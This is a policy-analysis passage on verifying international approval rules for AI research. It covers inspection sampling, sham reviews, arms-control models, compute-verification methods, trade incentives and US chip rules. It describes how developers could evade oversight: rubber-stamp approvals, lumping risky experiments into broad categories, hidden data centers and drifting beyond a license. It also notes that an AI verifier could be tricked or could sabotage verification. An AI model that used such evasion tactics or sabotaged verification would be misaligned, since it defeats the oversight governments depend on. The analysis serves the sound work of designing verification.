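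### What an inspector would need to see

To verify an approval rule, an inspector has to establish what officials permitted, whether the developer did that and nothing else, and whether anyone really reviewed the work. The evidence differs between the two kinds of approval.

| | Step-by-step approval | Program-level authorization |
|---|---|---|
| What officials permitted | A record of each decision, with the application, the evidence the reviewer read, the reviewer's name and the time | The license, with its declared scope, computing limit and conditions for stopping |
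| Whether the work matched | The code, data and computing power each step used | Total computing use, and whether the research still served its declared purpose |
| Whether anything is missing | Experiments without an application | Work outside the program, or work that continued after it should have stopped |
| Whether the review was real | Many decisions to sample | One decision, which officials made before most of the results existed |

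Step-by-step approval creates more records, but an inspector doesn't have to read them all. Suppose 20 of the 203 reviews in the hypothetical program were shams. An inspector who picked 20 records at random would have an 89% chance of including at least one sham. If the inspector recognized a sham only half the time, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 64%. That is well above the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's main example, though his figure concerns a secret advance, and a few careless reviews would be a much smaller offense.

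Under program-level authorization, a change of purpose is the hardest thing to check. A team licensed to make a model cheaper to run might discover a training method that makes the next model much more capable, and it could do so without exceeding its computing limit. Scher points out that the downstream effects of research are inherently hard to predict, so even the team might not know when its work had gone beyond the license. An inspector would have to look at the research itself, and a single license would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

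### Approval without review

A state could also comply only on paper, with officials signing every application without reading it. This doesn't have to start as a plan to cheat. If a developer files 100 applications a day and the government employs four reviewers, each application gets about 19 minutes. After several hundred harmless experiments, a reviewer may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless too.

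Inspectors could learn some of this from records. Approvals that all take the same few minutes, or reviewers who never ask a question, would look suspicious. A low refusal rate is weaker evidence, as the satellite licenses showed. Inspectors would learn more by slipping a few unsafe applications into the queue and seeing whether reviewers stopped them. The government would have to agree to this in advance, and could spoil the test by warning its reviewers.

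Scher suggests asking five or more employees from different parts of a company to sign regular statements that nobody is doing forbidden research. This would be cheap, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Under an agreement, reviewers could also sign similar statements about what they had read. The signatures would at least identify people who could be charged if the government wanted to prosecute.

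Very broad steps also let parties comply without much review. Under the Basel accord, for example, a loan to one of the safest companies in the world required the same capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up, so banks had a reason to choose the riskier loan and charge more interest. Some also bundled their loans and sold them to investors in ways that reduced their required capital more than their risk. By March 1998 the ten largest American bank groups had about $200 billion of such bundles outstanding, not counting mortgages. Jackson and colleagues stress that banks had other reasons to sell loans, but conclude that some banks' reported capital ratios were starting to lose their meaning.

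An AI developer could similarly put the most dangerous experiment it could find into a category of experiments that officials approve together. This would count as one reviewed step under the agreement, so the number of approvals would be a poor measure of how much risk reviewers had examined. Separate categories for riskier experiments would help, but developers would know better than officials which experiments belonged in them.

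### When proving compliance is dangerous

Reading the applications closely would expose many of these tricks, but governments may not want a rival's inspectors to read them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem has prevented a great many arms agreements. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But the inspectors would also learn other things, such as how to attack a military base they had checked for forbidden weapons.

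In their model, one state might arm itself and another watches. A deal deters secret arming if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is what the cheating state risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. S is the total value that the deal creates for the two states. W − V is how much better off the cheating state would be with its new weapons than if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of trying to build them. λ (lambda) is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that monitors detect the work if it hasn't yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. (The letters τ and δ had other meanings in the earlier formulas.)

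Suppose, with invented values, that S is 3, W − V is 20, k is 0.5 and δ is 0.99. If a round of cheating has a 10% chance of success, monitors need a 44% chance of detecting it. If it has a 15% chance of success, they need an 80% chance. But the monitored state can safely reveal only so much before the other state learns enough that it would do better to attack or build weapons of its own. If that limit came at a 60% chance of detection, the states could make a deal when cheating had a 10% chance of success, but not when it had a 15% chance. AI that speeds up research could also prevent a deal, by making a secret program more likely to succeed before anyone noticed.

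In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, however strong the temptation to cheat. They assume inspections cost almost nothing, whereas in Gan's model countries stop paying for them at some point. An AI agreement could therefore be limited by what inspections reveal or by what they cost.

Coe and Vaynman's strongest case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, and this contributed to the war in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might have revealed how weak its forces were. The most successful agreements of that period limited large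 warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

These examples concern weapons, and a private company's AI laboratory might hold fewer military secrets than an Iraqi palace. Coe and Vaynman expect the danger to be greatest when the activity is small and quick, resembles ordinary civilian work, or happens near other secrets. They contrast a ban on producing nuclear material, which needs a few large, slow plants, with a ban on turning that material into bombs, which a state could do at many military bases and disguise as ordinary explosives testing. In AI, a large training run is closer to producing the material, while small experiments are more like building the bomb.

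The same inspection can also be riskier for one state than for another. Coe and Vaynman compare an open country, with a free press and sites owned by civilian companies, to a closed one, with a secretive government and sites run by the military. In the closed country, inspectors would learn more that was new and more that was useful to an enemy. If Chinese laboratories worked more closely with the state than American ones, identical inspection rights might seem more threatening to Beijing than to Washington. But the United States would worry that inspections were riskier for it if its companies had more valuable methods to steal.

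The danger does not always prevent agreement. Coe and Vaynman describe how talks on intermediate-range missiles failed while the superpowers considered inspections too dangerous and succeeded when the danger seemed smaller. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home can lead states to take a calculated risk on intensive verification even when they expect deception.

### Which approval unit exposes more?

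Step-by-step approval would probably expose more secrets, because the applications together would form a running record of what worked, what failed and what the developer planned to try next. Scher notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. A single application could contain an idea that would save a rival months of work.

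A program license reveals less because it can't describe results that don't exist yet. But an inspector who wanted to rule out a change of purpose would still need access to the research. The advantage is therefore largest when the rival accepts checks on computing use alone.

Domestic officials could read every application without foreign inspectors seeing any at that stage. Foreign inspectors might then sample 20 of the 203 records, which would expose only about a tenth of the program, though a developer would still worry about which records they chose. An agreement might let the developer withhold a few records, but a cheating state would use that right to withhold the ones that showed its violations.

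Scher's catalog of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes a possible way around this. An AI system could read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw everything, that nobody could trick it and that it wasn't trying to sabotage the verification. Both governments would also have to trust the same AI with their developers' secrets, even though they were negotiating because they didn't fully trust AI.

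### What current methods can verify

Research on verification is furthest along for large-scale computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. It observes that checking most rules depends on identifying the models, data and code that a developer used, so that inspectors can test them. An approval rule needs this too, because an inspector can't match a training run to its approval without knowing what ran.

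Some checks can work from outside the computer. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electricity a single advanced chip drew during different jobs. From this alone they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a finished model and work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, including for models new to their system. The method also caught most attempts to disguise training as something else. But 30 mistakes per 1,000 checks would be a lot if each one led to a diplomatic accusation, and electricity use can't show whether a human approved the training.

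Inspectors could also repeat part of a computation to confirm that a developer described it truthfully, as Scher and Thiergart propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). They warn that methods for spreading one training run across many small sites could make it harder to decide which chips to monitor.

These checks could link an approval to the work it covered. Before a step began, the developer would compute a digital fingerprint of its code, data and settings, and the reviewer would sign the fingerprint. The state would then send it to its rival immediately. This would be safe because a well-made fingerprint doesn't reveal what it came from. If an inspector later repeated part of the step and the materials matched the fingerprint, the rival would know that somebody had approved this work before it started. Scher mentions a signed record of a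 company's code, kept for later audit, that could be a basis for this. This method would make it very difficult to backdate approvals, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewer had read anything before signing.

Parts of this system don't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme with special verification hardware in data centers and a shared data center, trusted by both sides, that runs checks without exposing the underlying information. It suggests that states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. In 2026, IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* still recommended that the United States set up a consortium to build test sites and a fully verifiable data center. It also recommended using US dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification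 measures.

Small experiments will probably remain hard to verify even if all of that succeeds. Scher cites research that examined the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world. An agreement that required approval for each experiment would therefore depend on developers to report most of their own work.

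Approval for each training run would be easier to check than approval for every experiment. The hypothetical program has only three runs, and each would use enough chips for inspectors to notice. Training runs are also where small discoveries turn into a more capable model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, according to Scher, so a developer usually needs bigger runs to find out which ones are useful. Reviewers would miss the early experiments, but they could examine the methods before a developer used them to train the next model. Approval for every experiment would be the stronger safeguard if states obeyed both rules perfectly, but with imperfect compliance, approval for each run might protect more.

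Secret data centers would escape all of these checks. Scher considers them the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies have the best chance of finding them. A secret project currently needs chips and skilled researchers, any of whom might talk. Once AI can do the research by itself, the project will need only the chips, and far fewer people will be able to report it.

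## What could bring a disadvantaged state into an agreement?

Even if two states have the same approval unit, approval may burden one more because it has fewer reviewers, slower officials or more secrets to protect. Negotiators could change what each state gains by joining or loses by staying out, instead of equalizing the units.

### Trade limits and extra time in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay their own limits by ten years. Members also had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could escape these restrictions by showing that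 it met the same limits.

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The economist Scott Barrett explains the Montreal Protocol's success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Countries usually have little reason to join an environmental treaty, because they benefit from other countries' efforts anyway. Barrett argues that the protocol's trade restrictions changed this by making each country want to join once enough others had. The threat to restrict trade was believable because CFC production could otherwise have moved to non-members, which gave members their own reasons to close their markets. The protocol's fund made joining worthwhile for poorer countries, which also made it easier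 to justify penalties for those that refused.

In an invented example of the tipping point, ten countries trade equally with one another. Joining the treaty costs a country 3, and every country, whether or not it joins, loses 1 for each trading partner on the other side of the treaty. If seven others have joined, staying out costs 7 and joining costs 3 + 2, or 5, so the country joins. If only five have joined, staying out costs 5 and joining costs 3 + 4, or 7, so it stays out.

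With only two rivals, neither can be drawn in by many other countries joining, and the threatened loss of trade has to exceed the whole cost of joining. Other countries could add pressure only if they were willing to restrict trade with the United States or China. CFC limits also brought the first countries to adopt them benefits that far exceeded the cost. Barrett cites US government estimates that the limits would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it well over $1 trillion in benefits, even if it acted alone. Nobody has a comparable estimate for approval rules.

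The Montreal Protocol's trade terms helped with compliance as well as participation. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop producing CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close its factories. But Russia had disclosed its problem, which a state with a secret AI program would not do.

The grace period only made joining easier. In AI, a ten-year exemption would probably outlast the race, and even a short one could shrink the leader's lead. Suppose the leader runs one experiment a day, submits them for approval in batches of ten, and waits three days for each batch, while the follower is exempt for a year. The leader would then work at 77% of full pace. Under Gan's constant-speed formulas, which assume the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap narrows, a six-month lead would shrink to 4.6 months over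 that year.

### The threat that might prevent a permanent second place

Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use the threat of throttling trade to get a mutual deal.

Gan's game offers some support for the claim about second place. He assumes that the two countries share control of AI equally whether they cooperate or race. If the follower instead expects 30% of the control either way, cooperation is worth 1.78 to it and racing 0.52, so it has a good reason to join. But successful cheating is still worth 3.2, and deterring it takes a 53% chance of detection, up from 32% with equal control. That much monitoring would reduce each country's payoff by 1.70, more than the 1.26 the follower gains by cooperating rather than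 racing. With these numbers, the agreement works only if the follower can expect at least 38% of the control. A weaker state might therefore sign a deal that kept it in second place and then cheat.

The game can also include trade threats and payments. Gan includes neither, so their values here are invented. The starting case is the one in which the agreement failed because one country carried an approval burden of 0.4 and the other carried none.

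| What the other country offers or threatens | Smallest value that saves the agreement | What it costs the other country |
|---|---|---|
| A payment the burdened country keeps even if it cheats | None works | The payment, whether or not the agreement lasts |
| A benefit that stops if the burdened country is caught | 0.25, if providing it costs no more than about 0.16 | The cost of the benefit for as long as the agreement lasts |
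| A loss of trade if the burdened country stays out or is caught | 0.25 | Lost trade and retaliation, but only if the threat fails |

An unconditional payment encourages the burdened country to join but does nothing to stop it from cheating. The other two options improve both participation and compliance, and a threat looks cheaper because it never has to be carried out if it works.

After paying for monitoring, the threatened country gets a payoff of about 0.75 from the agreement, compared with 1.0 from a race without the threat. It joins only because the threat makes staying out worse, and it would want to leave as soon as it could replace the trade it would lose.

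The calculation also leaves out retaliation. China has said it plans to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, including some in AI, chips and solar power, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. If each side can hurt the other about equally, a trade threat may change neither side's decision.

### Sharing what AI produces

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) recommends that the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. A state that co-owned the leading laboratory would have less reason to fear falling behind.

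Others have proposed shared laboratories for safety reasons. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Bilge under which only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and Wasil would reserve work above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. If such a laboratory did all the self-improvement research, it would need only one approval process, and differences between national reviewers would matter much less. However, the leader would have to bring its best methods into a laboratory where its rival could learn them.

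Access to finished products, such as medical models or computing time, would be a cheaper offer. In the game, a benefit worth 0.25 to the burdened country can save the agreement only if the provider loses less than about two-thirds of that amount by supplying it. Cash doesn't meet this condition, because the provider loses as much as the recipient gains. Software might, because another country can use it without depriving the owner of it.

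The provider must also be able to withdraw the benefit. A government can cut off access to a model running in its own data centers, but it can't take back a training method. Sharing methods would therefore encourage a state to join without giving it much reason to comply afterwards. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons made a similar bargain in 1968, promising peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. Some of that technology could also help a state make material for a bomb, and safe AI research is at least as hard to separate from dangerous research.

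### Waiting until named rivals join

A state might accept a strict rule but worry about being the only one to follow it. In Gan's game, that outcome is worse for the state than a race. An agreement could remove that risk by taking effect only after certain states had ratified it.

The case for this is particularly strong when the agreement requires openness. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one reader pointed out that if the United States carried out Plan A alone, China would immediately learn about American advances and could then build the designs that American regulators had rejected as too dangerous.

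A clause that delays an agreement until certain named states ratify it puts very little burden on a willing state at first, since that state isn't bound until the others are. But the clause also gives every named state a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and three decades later it still hasn't taken effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries responsible for 55% of industrial countries' emissions. After the United States withdrew, the protocol could not reach that total without Russia, which ratified in 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

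The Montreal Protocol set an easier condition, requiring ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world CFC use. An AI agreement could similarly require ratification by only the two or three states with the most capable developers. Even so, a six-month lead could disappear while a legislature was still debating ratification.

With this kind of clause, a state can be sure that its rival has signed, but not that the rival will comply.

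### Tightening the rule in turn

Two states could also start with program-level authorization and move to smaller approval units one step at a time, each continuing only if the other followed. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* similarly points out that arms control has historically relied more on ceilings, timetables and phased reductions than on demands to stop everything at once.

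States don't always need a treaty to begin cooperating. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later. They moved quickly partly because there were no inspections, but American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all of its promises.

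The table estimates what a state would risk by tightening its rule 30 days before its rival. It uses the pace formula, with one-day research cycles and three-day waits for each experiment or batch.

| New approval unit | Pace | Progress lost by moving 30 days early |
|---|---|---|
| One program, with a 30-day review each year | 0.92 | Starting point |
| Ten experiments | 0.77 | 4.6 days |
| Five experiments | 0.63 | 4.3 days |
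| One experiment | 0.25 | 11.3 days |

Going straight from reviewing programs to reviewing single experiments would put 20 days of progress at risk. If the state moved in stages, it would lose fewer than five days before finding out whether its rival would take the first step too. The rivals could also take turns going first.

The two sides wouldn't need the same unit of approval at each stage. If the follower's research cycle took four days, it could file experiments in twos or threes and slow down about as much as a leader that filed daily experiments in tens. But they would have to agree on the length of each side's cycle, and both would have a reason to exaggerate their burden.

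Tightening the rules gradually could improve compliance as well as participation. A state that suspected cheating could go back one step without abandoning the agreement, so a false alarm would do less damage. But the last step is the most burdensome and the hardest to check, so a cautious government might stop before it, at approval for each training run.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a looser arrangement in which two countries would each reduce AI risks for their own security, whatever the other did, and would talk about their safety practices. Neither would have to trust the other's promises. But each would adopt only the precautions it already considered worthwhile, so the arrangement would do little for a country that wanted step-by-step approval and feared falling behind.

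### Is Plan A a good bargain for both sides?

Plan A relies on several of these terms, combining audited data centers with open research and a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. Its critics doubt the bargain would hold, partly because one side might gain by signing in bad faith.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of winning, and concludes that such a project would not be worth starting. An unnamed reader of its announcement disagreed, arguing that China might sign in order to slow the United States and continue in secret, and that it would benefit even if the secret project never won. The reader suggested a more pragmatic description of Plan A, in which the United States gives up part of its lead to do several years of safety research for the world, knowing that China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave.

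This objection is strongest if inspectors are slow, and much weaker if they catch violations early. Gan assumes that once the cheat is caught, both countries race on equal terms, so the cheat has gained nothing. If it has instead already gained 15 percentage points of control, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32% to about 38%, a level the countries would still pay for. The agreement fails if the cheat gains more than about 17 points. Its rival is then so far behind that it would do better to keep waiting than to resume racing, so the threat to resume no longer deters cheating.

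*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises the opposite worry, that China may see little reason to sign. In Plan A's scenario, fear of falling behind brings China in. The critic puts the current American lead in models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other technologies, so a confident rising power might not believe it needed such an invasive deal to avoid defeat. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a Hong Kong forum on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao wants regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding back the technology. He advises the government and does not speak for it, but his remarks lend some support to the critic's view.

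In an exchange with a critic, one Plan A author conceded that the case for China joining would be much weaker if China caught up, or didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the author argued that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind generally has a greater need for one. The critic accepted this. It is a good answer to the worry that neither side would ever want an agreement, but both have to want one at the same time. That seems most likely when each is unsure who would win.

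The critic also objected to how Plan A would punish a serious breach. Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own as a result. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's did, China might gain by triggering the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, in turn, might fear an erratic American president. Experts could also easily disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can show that a missile is in the air. The author's general defense was that the plan would still be better than no agreement. But a government might reasonably prefer a vague risk from AI to giving its main rival the power to cripple its economy.

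### The November chip rule

The United States already restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, which China wants. On 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule on the remote use of these chips took effect. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centers in other countries, which gave them access to chips they could not import. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions this way.

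Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides companies based in China or owned by Chinese parents with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. The public can comment until 19 January.

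The United States could use its licensing rule as a bargaining asset because it can still change the rule. It could grant licenses while China complied with an approval rule and withdraw them if inspectors found a violation. Since the restriction is already in force, lifting it would be a reward, which Beijing might find easier to accept publicly than giving in to a new threat.

The value of that reward depends on how quickly China can make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares a strict American policy with one that lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers, and estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have in 2030.

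| | US lets China rent chips | US enforces strict controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip production grows slowly | 5 times as much | 17 times as much |
| China's chip production grows quickly | 3 times as much | 5 times as much |

The American decision matters a great deal if China's production grows slowly, but the United States has much less to offer if that production grows quickly. Strict controls may themselves encourage China to build its own supply.

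Rewarding a state with chips also makes it easier for that state to cheat. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader is much harder to deter. Renting out computing power would be safer than exporting chips, since the provider could watch for large training runs and cut off a customer that broke the rules. Rhodium considers it necessary to close the routes for smuggling and unregulated rental before adopting either policy. An agreement would also require closing them.

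Chinese officials treated the U.S. data-center chip rule as a hostile act. The Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China would "do what is necessary", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) notes that a deadline for a minerals deal was also approaching, which gave Beijing some leverage.

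The rule may also confirm what many Chinese commentators already suspected. In September, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI want to contain China. Huxiu's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴* (2026) compares a joint slowdown to a famous banquet at which the host planned to have his guest killed. It predicts that testing and monitoring requirements would turn American industry standards into international rules, and that Washington would call China irresponsible if it refused them.

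Some American proposals make this suspicion easy to understand. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes the former official Chris McGuire, who wants safety agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Amodei would slow American development but keep the chip controls to protect the American lead. China would have to accept limits and still not get the chips, which sounds much like the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib expect it to refuse. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts an exchange in Beijing in which an American columnist pointed out that Washington and Moscow had needed over ten years after the Cuban Missile Crisis to work up to nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

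According to Barrett, the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with countries that stayed out was believable because members had their own reasons to do it. The United States likewise has its own reasons to restrict chips, so China can believe that it would do so after a violation. But those reasons would remain if China complied, so the promise to lift the restrictions is much harder to believe. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by stating how a country could escape the restrictions. The November rule has no such condition, so a Chinese developer that submitted every experiment for approval would face the same license requirement as one that submitted none.
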